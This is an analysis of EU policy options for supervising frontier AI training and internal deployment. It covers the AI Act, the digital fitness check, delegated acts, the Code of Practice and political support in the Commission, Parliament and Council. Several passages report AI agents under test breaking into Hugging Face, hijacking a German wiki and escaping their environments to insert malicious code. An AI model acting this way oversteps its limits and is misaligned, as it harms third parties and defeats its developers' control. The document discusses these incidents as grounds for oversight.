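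Under the present Act, a developer can avoid the clearest duties for a model by not offering it in Europe. If the duties were tied to the company instead, the developer would have to report the model anyway, and could avoid this only by withdrawing all its general-purpose models from Europe. The rule might therefore lead to fewer delays of individual models but a greater risk that some companies leave the European market.

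For a developer with billions in European sales, leaving the market would cost far more than writing reports. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority, but restored it with changes about four weeks later. A developer that has few European customers and fears its files might leak could more easily decide to stay out of the market. Exempting companies with low European sales would keep them in the market, but it would also exempt a powerful laboratory that sells very little there. A better compromise might be to require a short notice from every seller and full reports only from those with substantial European revenue.

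### How foreign governments might react

The airline emissions law suggests that winning in court may not be enough. China barred its airlines from complying without permission, and the United States passed a law allowing its government to forbid American airlines to take part. The EU suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents, although the Court had upheld it.

Files on unreleased models would be far more sensitive than emissions data. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If Washington stopped Oakfield from releasing a model, it might also forbid the company to describe that model to Brussels. Oakfield would then have to break one government's rules or leave the European market. American pressure on EU technology rules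 in general would make a compromise harder.

China's Data Security Law already prohibits organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement authorities without official approval. The European Commission met this problem when it investigated Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. It asked the company's European subsidiaries for emails stored in China, and Nuctech argued that handing them over would break Chinese law. The EU courts refused to suspend the request while the case continued, but China's commerce ministry concluded in January 2025 that EU investigations of this kind were a trade barrier.

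Other governments could also copy the rule. If the EU may demand files on an American company's unreleased models because the company sells a chatbot in Europe, China could demand the same from a European developer that sells in China. EU lawmakers would have to accept that.

The EU could reduce the conflict by asking only for a notice that the model exists and a short summary of its risks, and by accepting the summaries developers already write for California. It could also excuse a company from answering a question if the company proves that a foreign law forbids the answer. But governments could then protect their own companies by making such answers illegal, and the exemption would be most useful for the models those governments consider most sensitive.

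## Could the digital fitness check lead to these changes?

Duties for companies that sell in Europe would require amending the AI Act, as would most other ways of supervising models before release. Normally only the European Commission can propose an amendment. The Commission is currently reviewing the EU's digital laws together in the digital fitness check, so supporters of new duties might hope to start there.

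### What a fitness check can do

A fitness check evaluates a group of laws rather than one. Under its standard procedure, the Commission asks whether the laws achieve their aims, what they cost, whether they are consistent with one another, whether people still need them, and whether the EU achieves more than member states could alone. It collects evidence from the public, and a quality-control panel called the Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the draft. If the findings reveal a gap, any change to the law still requires a Commission proposal, normally with an impact assessment, and adoption by the Parliament and the Council.

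Fitness checks can lead to new duties as well as cuts. The Commission's October 2024 fitness check of consumer law found gaps in the protection of people online, and the Commission then began work on a Digital Fairness Act. Pliauškaitė (2026), in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, reports that the proposal is expected at the end of 2026, over two years after the findings. At that pace, findings in March 2027 would lead to a proposal in about May 2029, just before the next European elections.

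The Commission launched the digital fitness check on 19 November 2025, the day it proposed the Digital Omnibus. According to the mandate reproduced on Europalov's Norwegian tracking page, *Digital egnethetskontroll*, the Commission is to analyse how the digital rules interact, what they cost businesses in total, and how well they support the EU's competitiveness, values and fundamental rights. The call for evidence and the public consultation closed on 11 March 2026.

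The call asked in particular about the combined effect of the rules on people, businesses and authorities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation in inquiry on Digital Fitness Check* (2026). The Commission wanted practical examples, such as overlapping obligations (data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, 2026). The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that made a submission, also lists consistent definitions, the relationship between regulators and opportunities for streamlining among the call's subjects.

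Most of these questions concern activities covered by several rules, whereas it is unclear whether the main duties apply to internal deployment at all. The question about definitions is more relevant, because the Act treats systems and models differently when a company uses them only internally. The Commission could report this inconsistency without first deciding whether it wants new duties. It could also examine incident reporting, since nobody has explained which obligation OpenAI's report on the German wiki was meant to fulfil.

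### What respondents asked for

The Commission received slightly under 200 submissions, more than 60% of them from industry. At most about 80 came from others, including consumer groups, civil liberties organisations and public bodies. The call for evidence on the Digital Fairness Act drew over 4,000 submissions.

Companies and their associations mostly asked for fewer or simpler rules. CCIA Europe's *Response to the European Commission's Digital Fitness Check Consultation* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, makes 18 recommendations that go beyond the Omnibus. The first is to remove duplicate compliance processes for the same risk. Bitkom's *Digital Fitness Check of the European Commission* also asks the Commission to remove overlaps, on behalf of Germany's digital industry. Meta (2026) called EU regulation a primary cause of Europe's decline in digital competitiveness.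 The International Center for Law & Economics wanted the Commission to revise or repeal even measures whose claimed benefits were merely uncertain. Some industry respondents went further and asked for a moratorium on new digital laws until existing problems are solved, which would rule out extending the AI Act in the meantime.

*The "digital fitness check" turns into group therapy for digital industry players* (Szczepanski, 2026) describes many of the submissions as lists of accumulated frustrations. That is unkind but mostly fits the other accounts. The complaints could still be right, since a company may well have to report one security breach to several authorities under different deadlines.

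On the other side, *The digital rulebook is fit for purpose* (2026), from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, asked for stronger enforcement and for the Commission to close gaps. This comes closest to asking for more duties, but EDRi's summary of its response does not connect those gaps with AI laboratories. *Response to the Call for Evidence for the Digital Fitness Check* (2026), from the civil liberties organisation Liberties, disputed the assumption that rules protecting people's rights harm business. Consumer organisations and some public bodies also saw enforcement as the main problem. The respondents most sympathetic to regulation were largely defending existing law.

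Pliauškaitė's summary of the responses lists complaints about the AI Act's definitions, its overlap with sector rules, its deadlines and the lack of technical standards. It mentions neither frontier training nor internal deployment. A summary of nearly 200 documents can miss a few, so some respondents may have raised these subjects, but hardly anyone seems to have asked for the Act to cover earlier stages of a model's life.

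The timing partly explains this. The consultation closed four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and before Anthropic discovered its own incidents. Respondents could have cited Apollo Research's 2025 report on internal deployment, but not the events that are now the best evidence for earlier supervision. The Commission is free to use that later evidence, but if it relied only on the submissions, it would have little reason to consider unreleased models.

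### What the Commission plans for 2027

In March, Pliauškaitė expected the Commission to publish a communication with the results in the first quarter of 2027. It had apparently not done so by early November 2026. Its *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, dated 4 November, mentions no results, but reports that Virkkunen intends to continue a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of digital law.

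The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) came out the same day. Its introduction lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the challenges facing the EU, alongside Russian attacks, high energy prices and wildfires. For companies, the Commission promises to simplify digital rules, support AI in five industries and strengthen cyber preparedness. Stronger cyber preparedness might help potential victims of rogue agents, but it is different from supervising the companies that build them.

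The work programme also includes a "digital transformation package". The Commission plans to propose it in the second quarter of 2027, covering simplification and copyright, according to *What the European Commission 2027 Work Programme means for UK tech* (2026) by techUK, a British technology trade association. If the fitness check results appear on time, they will come out just before this package, which would make it the most likely place for any quick follow-up. An amendment on internal deployment would fit awkwardly into a proposal about simplification and copyright.

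The programme as a whole leaves little space for a large new project. Ekonomist's *AB'nin 2027 öncelikleri rekabetçilik ve enerji fiyatları olacak* (2026), a Turkish report on the Commission's press conference, counts 23 new initiatives, 10 of which have simplification as a main aim. Daily Baltic's *Commission scales back 2027 legislative plans* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to prioritise laws already under negotiation. But Maroš Šefčovič, one of the two commissioners who presented the programme, said the Commission could propose other initiatives if necessary, so the programme doesn't rule out an extension after another serious incident.

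Cost would be a minor obstacle to new duties. The Commission aims to cut administrative costs by 25% from a baseline of about €150 billion, or €37.5 billion a year, and expects its 12 simplification packages to save €22.3 billion once they are fully in force. If the AI Office received 100 internal deployment reports a year and each cost a company €50,000 to write, the total would be €5 million, or about 0.02% of those savings. The Commission might still not want to introduce a new report, because it has promised to reduce reporting.

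The Commission faced a similar request in its first review of the Digital Markets Act. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the review received over 450 contributions and that many participants wanted the law to cover AI and cloud computing. In April, the Commission decided not to add generative AI to the services the law covers, mainly because it considered broad amendments premature after two years of application.

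The Commission could say the same about the AI Act with more force, because by the end of March 2027 it will have had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for less than eight months. But in one respect the answer would be weaker than it was for digital markets, since enforcement experience won't show how well the Act's duties work for models they may not cover.

### Five ways to change the rules

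The Commission can use any of the other routes in the table without waiting for the fitness check, though some need other institutions or the companies to agree. The dates are estimates based on how long earlier procedures took, assuming that work starts around the beginning of 2027.

| Route | Who decides | What it can change | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | The Commission | How the Commission interprets the Act | Spring 2027 |
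| Revised Code of Practice | Experts draft it with the AI Office's support; each company decides whether to sign | What signatories promise to do | Autumn 2027 |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | The 10^25 FLOP threshold, the criteria for the upper tier and the contents of technical documentation | Second half of 2027 |
| Review under Article 112 | The Commission, which reports to the Parliament and the Council | Nothing directly | August 2028 for the AI Office's powers; August 2029 for the whole Act |
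| New legislative proposal | The Commission proposes; the Parliament and the Council adopt | Any part of the Act, within the limits of the treaties | Early 2028 without a full impact assessment; late 2028 with one |

New guidelines would be the quickest option. The Commission opened its consultation on the guidelines for general-purpose models in April 2025 and published the guidelines that July. The first Code took longer, from the end of September 2024 to July 2025, because hundreds of participants commented on several drafts. A revision of the Code limited to internal use could be faster.

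A delegated act is a rule the Commission makes under powers that the original law gives it. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by three more. A delegated act can't change the essential elements of a law, so the Commission can use one to move the computation threshold but not to decide that a company with nothing on the market is a provider.

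Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to assess by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers, and to report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. These dates are from before the Omnibus, which postponed several other deadlines in the Act. The assessment of the Office's powers is more useful for this debate, because the Commission could conclude that the Office needs access to models that are not for sale.

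The Commission had also planned an earlier review. techUK's *EU Commission announced 2026 work programme* gives the third quarter of 2026 as the date for reviews of how the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act were being implemented. That date is unreliable, since the Commission finished its Digital Markets Act review in April. The AI Act entry probably refers to something narrower than the evaluation due in 2029. Article 112 also lets the Commission propose amendments whenever necessary, so it can act before any of these reviews is finished.

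The original AI Act entered into force 39 months after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. The Omnibus took about eight months. If the Commission included an extension in its package for the second quarter of 2027, and the Parliament and the Council worked as fast as they did on the Omnibus, the extension could become law in early 2028. That schedule would leave no time for a proper impact assessment, and the lack of one would be a serious weakness if a company challenged the law in court. If the Commission took a year for the assessment, it would make its proposal in early 2028, and the extension would become law in late 2028 at best, or in 2031 at the pace of the original Act.

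### Which duties need a new law?

The next table shows how far each route could advance the three proposals. It leaves out the Article 112 review, which could recommend any of them but could not introduce them.

| Proposed duty | Guidelines | Revised Code | Delegated act | New law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a training run for a model meant for sale in the EU | Can clarify the existing duty, but not move the deadline | Signatories could give notice earlier and in more detail | Can change only which runs count | Needed for an earlier deadline that binds everyone |
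| Notice for a model that is not for sale | Possible for planned use in the EU, if courts accept Recital 97 | A voluntary promise | No | Needed |
| Reports on internal use before release | Possible for use in the EU, if courts accept Recital 97 | Enough for signatories | Only a description after release | Needed to bind everyone |
| Reports on a model that is never released | As above | A voluntary promise | No | Needed |
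| Licence for training or internal use | No | No | No | Needed |

The Commission could achieve the most through guidelines by adopting Pistillo's reading of Recital 97 and adding that a company planning internal use in the EU must give notice of the training run. This would cover some models that never reach customers, though a court might reject that reading.

Changing the Code is the most practical way to get reports on internal use without a new law. A revised Code could make the detailed model report due when employees start to rely on the model, rather than at release, and call for updates after important changes. This would have a reasonable legal basis for models a company intends to sell, because the Commission considers that the upper-tier duties already apply during development.

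A promise in the Code about research models that are not for sale would go beyond the Act, and the Commission probably couldn't fine a company for breaking it. Stricter terms might also drive signatories away, and Meta has not signed even the current Code.

A delegated act could do a little more than move the threshold. Article 53 lets the Commission update, in light of technological developments, the annex that lists what technical documentation must contain. The Commission could add a description of how the company used the model before release, what access the model had and what incidents occurred. This would bind even providers that haven't signed the Code. But a company might object that its internal practices are not a technological development. The AI Office would also receive the description only on request and after the period of internal use had ended.

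None of these shortcuts would work for licensing, because the Act gives the Commission no power to refuse permission for training. Signatories could agree in the Code to wait 30 days before a large run, but a company that ignored an objection would only be breaking a promise. Licensing would also need rules on deadlines, appeals and penalties, which the Parliament and the Council would have to write into the law. Even if the Commission decided on licensing as soon as the fitness check ended, a carefully prepared law would take until at least 2028 to adopt, and companies would probably need time to comply after that.

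A notice or a reporting duty could develop in stages. If signatories reported on internal use for a year under a revised Code, the Commission would learn how much the reports cost, how often they led to further questions and which companies refused to take part, and could use this evidence in an impact assessment. But companies could also cite a successful Code as proof that a new law was unnecessary, so the Commission would need to examine separately the models that the Code had left out.

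## Is there political support for new duties after the turn to simplification?

A binding duty to announce training runs or report on internal models would need a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the Parliament and the agreement of enough governments in the Council. In 2025 and the first half of 2026, all three institutions were working to make EU digital law lighter. The incidents of summer 2026 revived calls for stricter rules, but most politicians making them want compensation for victims or better enforcement of the AI Act. Hardly anyone in office has asked for notices, routine reports or licences.

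### From the liability directive to the Omnibus

The turn to simplification began in February 2025, when the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal to help people claim compensation for harm from AI. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of the drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Jozef Síkela, who spoke for the Commission when the Parliament debated the matter in October 2026, gave a different reason. He said the Commission had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Both accounts may be true, but if Síkela is right, supporters of new duties have to persuade national governments as well as the Commission.

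The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. On 26 March 2026 the Parliament voted for its own version by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* explains that this vote only set the Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council. The two institutions reached a provisional agreement by mid-May, and the Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June. According to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), 14 further amendments from two groups on the right, Patriots for Europe and the European Conservatives and Reformists, all failed.

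The law entered into force on 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Lawmakers had settled the text before the attack, so the large majorities for simplification are weak evidence of how they would now vote on supervising AI laboratories.

The table shows the main changes, drawn mostly from the Council's document and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

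| Subject | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | The same for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
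| Staff's understanding of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI that creates intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | From 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

For companies that build general-purpose models, the main change in the Omnibus was that the AI Office now also supervises the systems they build on their own models. The Omnibus kept the two tiers of duties, the computation threshold, and the rule that placing a model on the market triggers the duties. It neither weakened the rules for frontier models nor extended them to earlier stages.

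The ban on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images shows that a simplification law can also add a strict new rule. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (Brussels Times, 2026) reports that breaches can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's proposal did not include the ban, but the Parliament added it in March and it applied by December. The EU can therefore move fast when the victims are easy to identify and the large political groups agree.

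But lawmakers took care not to restrict development. A recital in the European Parliament's March position, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), stated that the ban should not stop providers from "developing their technical capabilities" to generate images. The proposed notices, internal reports and licences would all regulate development.

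### The Commission's official confidence

In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen told Reuters that the EU was "well equipped" to deal with the risks and that the AI Act covered a model's whole life cycle. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview programme on AI liability, that she took the same position at an AI summit in Dublin that month.

Virkkunen considers the danger real but the existing law adequate. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish report, she called the cases of developers losing control of their own services very serious. She also warned that competition might lead companies to release products they had not tested enough. The Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers, along with guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

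Several outside observers disagree about the law. Huijts, a competition lawyer, writes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that internal research models and pre-release testing generally fall outside the Act. The New York Times took a similar view of the July attack, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

The Commission has a tactical reason not to concede that the Act leaves out unreleased models. If it proposed to extend the Act to them, a developer could cite the proposal as evidence that the present Act does not cover them, and refuse to answer questions. Virkkunen may therefore express confidence in the Act even if her officials see a gap. Her confidence still makes a proposal less likely in the near future, because she would have to explain why a law she called sufficient needed changing.

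The rest of the Commission looks less settled. In her State of the Union address in September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke about agents escaping their environments and inserting malicious code, and about the possibility of self-improving systems. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times reported later that month that she and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, and that they worried about the economic and geopolitical consequences if other countries did not follow.

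Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, told all 27 commissioners on 4 September that Europe should worry less about winning the race to develop AI and more about using it. 24 Chasa's *ЕС ще залага на изкуствен интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian article based on Politico's reporting, also reports that he saw AI as Europe's best chance to speed up growth in fields from health care to defence. His argument is compatible with rules for AI laboratories, most of which are American or Chinese. If Europe mainly buys AI, it has an interest in its suppliers being safe. But it also needs their newest models promptly, and it has little to bargain with if they threaten to withhold them.

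### Parliament's argument about liability

The clearest recent evidence of the Parliament's views is the debate of 22 October 2026. It was officially about global AI governance, but speakers spent much of it arguing about whether AI companies should pay for the harm their models do.

Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal of the liability directive a big mistake and urged the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which the manufacturer has to pay. According to Stanciuc, she wants a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI as well as finished products. This demand came closest to earlier supervision, and it would apply directly to the attack on Hugging Face.

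Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped lead the negotiations on the original AI Act, explains why the Act does not meet this demand. He told Tech Policy Press that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. People who sue still have to prove fault and show that the AI caused their loss, which is difficult when a system makes its own decisions. His argument concerns what happens after harm, and although he could also support duties to report before release, his reported comments do not ask for them.

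Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), led the Parliament's work on the Omnibus with the Irish liberal Michael McNamara. Soares reports her view that anyone calling for further rules now must come from a "different planet", and that Europe has to lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules. She also argued that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act and that parts of it do not apply yet. This last point is weaker for frontier models than for high-risk systems, because the duties and fines for general-purpose models were already in force when she spoke.

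The EPP is not united, however. Axel Voss, a German member from von der Leyen's own national party, has said that enforcement of the Act falls short of what he wants and that the EU has neglected liability. In the debate he proposed an international inspection system modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing, incident notification and liability rules. The testing would apply before AI systems enter the market, so it would not cover models that a company never sells. A duty to report incidents could cover them, because a laboratory accident is an incident whether or not the model is for sale.

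These divisions matter because the Socialists, the Greens, the Left and the liberal Renew group together hold only about 310 of Parliament's 720 seats. If every member voted, a bill would need 361, so even with all four groups in favour, about 50 votes would have to come from the EPP or groups further right. Renew's support is also uncertain. In the debate, Renew's McNamara called for talks with China and the United States, and Soares does not report him taking a side on liability.

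Members agree more easily when the subject is international. The Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution calling for a global agreement on technologies with security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution is not binding and covers many other subjects, so members could vote for it without accepting any cost to European companies. It still helps supporters of new duties a little, because international inspectors would need to know where the large models are, and requiring notice of training runs in Europe would be a modest first step.

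### What national governments want

The best-documented government positions date from November 2025, just before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Besliu (2025), in *What's Driving the EU's AI Act Shake-Up?*, reports that Denmark, which then chaired the Council, wanted a sweeping overhaul and a decision on which digital rules to keep, revise or repeal. Germany warned against changing the Act's structure or aims but joined Denmark in asking for a one-year delay to the rules for high-risk systems. The Netherlands supported lighter burdens but preferred clearer enforcement to later deadlines.

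None of these positions dealt with unreleased models. Germany's defence of the Act's original scope could count against an extension, since that scope excludes development before release. The Dutch preference for clarity may help supporters of an extension most, because they could present a rule on internal use as a way to settle a legal question that companies and regulators now dispute.

A law needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands together account for about 24%, so they could neither block nor pass a proposal by themselves. France, Italy, Spain and Poland would matter at least as much, but their governments do not seem to have taken public positions on training runs or internal deployment.

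More recent evidence of political support is mixed. On 21 October 2026, the day before the debate in the Parliament, the Council agreed its position on another simplification law, which covers data protection and cyber-incident reports. But Finland is leading an initiative with Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the initiative, and the EU has backed it.

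Italy has gone furthest on liability. Its Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, lets anyone harmed by an AI system ask a court to order the disclosure of evidence, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. Courts can also presume that the AI caused the damage unless the defendant proves otherwise, and victims can sue the liability insurer directly. The withdrawn EU directive contained similar rules on evidence and causation. If other countries write their own versions, the Commission will find it easier to justify a common liability law on internal market grounds. The decree offers much less support for a notice or licence requirement, because it does not regulate training.

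### Companies that ask for rules and companies that resist them

In July 2025, 56 European AI companies, including Mistral AI of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany, sent the Commission a letter urging it to pause and simplify parts of the Act, arguing that compliance costs could stifle innovation. The letter predates the incidents by more than a year and does not address the three proposals. Few of these companies are likely to train models above 10^25 FLOP, so most would have no compliance costs under a duty limited to such models. They might still oppose it, either because they dislike new rules in general or because they hope to train larger models later.

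In October 2025 the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American lobby group whose members include Apple, Meta and Amazon, began a campaign to simplify all EU digital law. In its *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), CCIA Europe asked for later deadlines, a legal mandate for regulators to promote innovation, and the extension of small companies' exemptions to companies of every size. It argued that a system's risk comes from its nature and its use in deployment, and called company size a "deeply flawed" measure of risk. It would therefore probably oppose duties that start at training or apply only to the largest developers. But it supported a single platform for reporting incidents to all the relevant authorities, which a duty to report AI accidents could use without adding another procedure.

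Some frontier companies now want more regulation. OpenAI's chief scientist has called for mandatory safety rules, and Anthropic supports compulsory transparency. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In September, Anthropic head Dario Amodei proposed that leading companies coordinate on safety standards and limits to "pace the frontier".

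These calls weaken the claim that any new duty would cripple the industry, but they are not requests for European law. In June, OpenAI proposed a single American law that would override state laws, and a company that dislikes 50 sets of rules is unlikely to welcome another from Brussels. Amodei's plan may create more demand for public rules than he intended. Huijts points out that an agreement among competitors to limit development could breach EU competition law, particularly if it restricts innovation or disadvantages new entrants. If the law imposed the same safety duties on all companies, they would have less need for such agreements.

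### Pressure from Washington

The US government is the strongest outside opponent. Besliu cites a Financial Times report that EU officials discussed changes to digital rules, including the AI Act, with the Trump administration before the Omnibus. The Commission replied that the United States would not decide its agenda. Soares reported that in July 2026, after the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Trump has also called the idea that AI could threaten human existence a "hoax".

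New duties for frontier models would fall mostly on American companies, so Washington could easily present them as another attack on them. The Google case shows that the Commission will enforce existing law despite such threats. But the Commission does not have to propose a new law, and officials can postpone one without explaining why. Trade pressure is therefore more likely to prevent a proposal than to stop the AI Office from using its existing powers.

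### What safety organisations ask for

Campaigners have also focused on enforcement. In July 2026 SaferAI, a safety organisation, helped organise a letter urging von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet, its policy lead, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and to start with areas such as cyber risks, without neglecting dangers that have not yet caused a visible accident. The open letter of November 2026 from three other organisations made a similar request.

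This is a sensible priority for groups with few staff, and stronger use of Article 91 might expose the limits of the present law. But it leaves no organised campaign for new duties. Wider civil society has been defending existing rules. In November 2025, more than 120 groups signed an open letter against the Omnibus, calling it the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history.

The most direct support comes from advisers. Jahangir reports that scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of AI models developed for internal use in Europe. In November, the EU's Ethics Advice Mechanism published its own advice, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, on governing AI for safety, security and human agency. Such advice cannot force the Commission to act, but officials who want to act can cite it in an impact assessment.

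### Which proposal has the best chance?

A notice of large training runs is the most feasible of the three as a binding law. Even a government committed to simplification would struggle to call a short form from perhaps a dozen companies a burden. But nobody with power is campaigning for it. Members of the Parliament angry about the attack on Hugging Face have little reason to push for a notice that would not have prevented it. If it passes, it will most likely be as a small part of a larger law, presented as a clarification of who has to notify.

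A duty to report incidents is much easier to support than the other proposed duties. Voss wants incident notification, OpenAI has already reported accidents to the Commission, and a rule that covers tests would answer the main complaint about the July attack. Reports on internal deployment face more resistance because they would be longer, more sensitive and required regularly, and the Commission has promised to cut reporting costs by a quarter. Supporters would do better to seek the incident duty first and pursue the regular reports through the Code of Practice, where they need no vote in the Parliament or the Council.

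A licensing requirement for training or internal use has almost no chance of being adopted at present. No group in the October debate asked for one, and Síkela said governments were reluctant to accept even the much milder liability directive. The AI Office also has too few staff to run a licensing system. In July it had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, but the 2027 budget still has to fund them. Even if all of them went to these two teams, they would have 110 people, well short of the 160 that Pour Demain recommended.

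Recruitment may be as difficult as the budget. In November 2025 the Office had no head of its safety unit and no chief scientific adviser, and observers blamed low salaries and slow hiring. The Parliament's position on the Omnibus included a clause that would have legally required the EU to give the Office adequate resources, so there is some support for fixing this. Until then, opponents of any new duty can reasonably ask who would enforce it.

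On this evidence, the EU will more likely than not adopt none of the three as binding law before the 2029 European elections. A liability act is a stronger candidate, because two large groups want one and Voss's views suggest that part of the EPP could join them. It could help earlier supervision if it covered testing and let victims demand evidence, because companies would then have to keep better records of what their internal models do, and lawmakers could attach an incident duty to it. But it would also take up much of the time and goodwill available for AI legislation, and its supporters might then consider the problem solved.

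### What would change the odds

A serious accident with European victims would increase political support for new duties the most. The intrusions of 2026 mostly hit technology companies, and nobody showed measurable harm from the hijacked German wiki. If an agent under test shut down a hospital in Lyon, members of the EPP would find it much harder to argue that the present rules are enough. The legislature might then act in months, as it did on intimate images. A law written that quickly could include a poorly designed licensing requirement, since a ban or a permit looks like a stronger response than making companies file a form.

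A developer could also change the debate by refusing to cooperate. The Commission is already looking into the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. If a company told the AI Office that the Act gives it no right to ask about an unreleased model, and a court agreed, Virkkunen could no longer say that the law covers the whole life cycle. The Commission could then propose an extension without contradicting itself. Companies make this less likely by answering every question voluntarily, which may be one reason for them to do so.

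American law could move the debate either way. The competitiveness argument weakens as more developers write reports for California and New York that they could also send to the EU. A federal law with similar duties would also make it harder for the US government to call a European version discriminatory. If Congress instead overrode the state laws without replacing them with anything comparable, a European duty would stand alone, and the commissioners would have more reason than they do now to fear acting without other countries.
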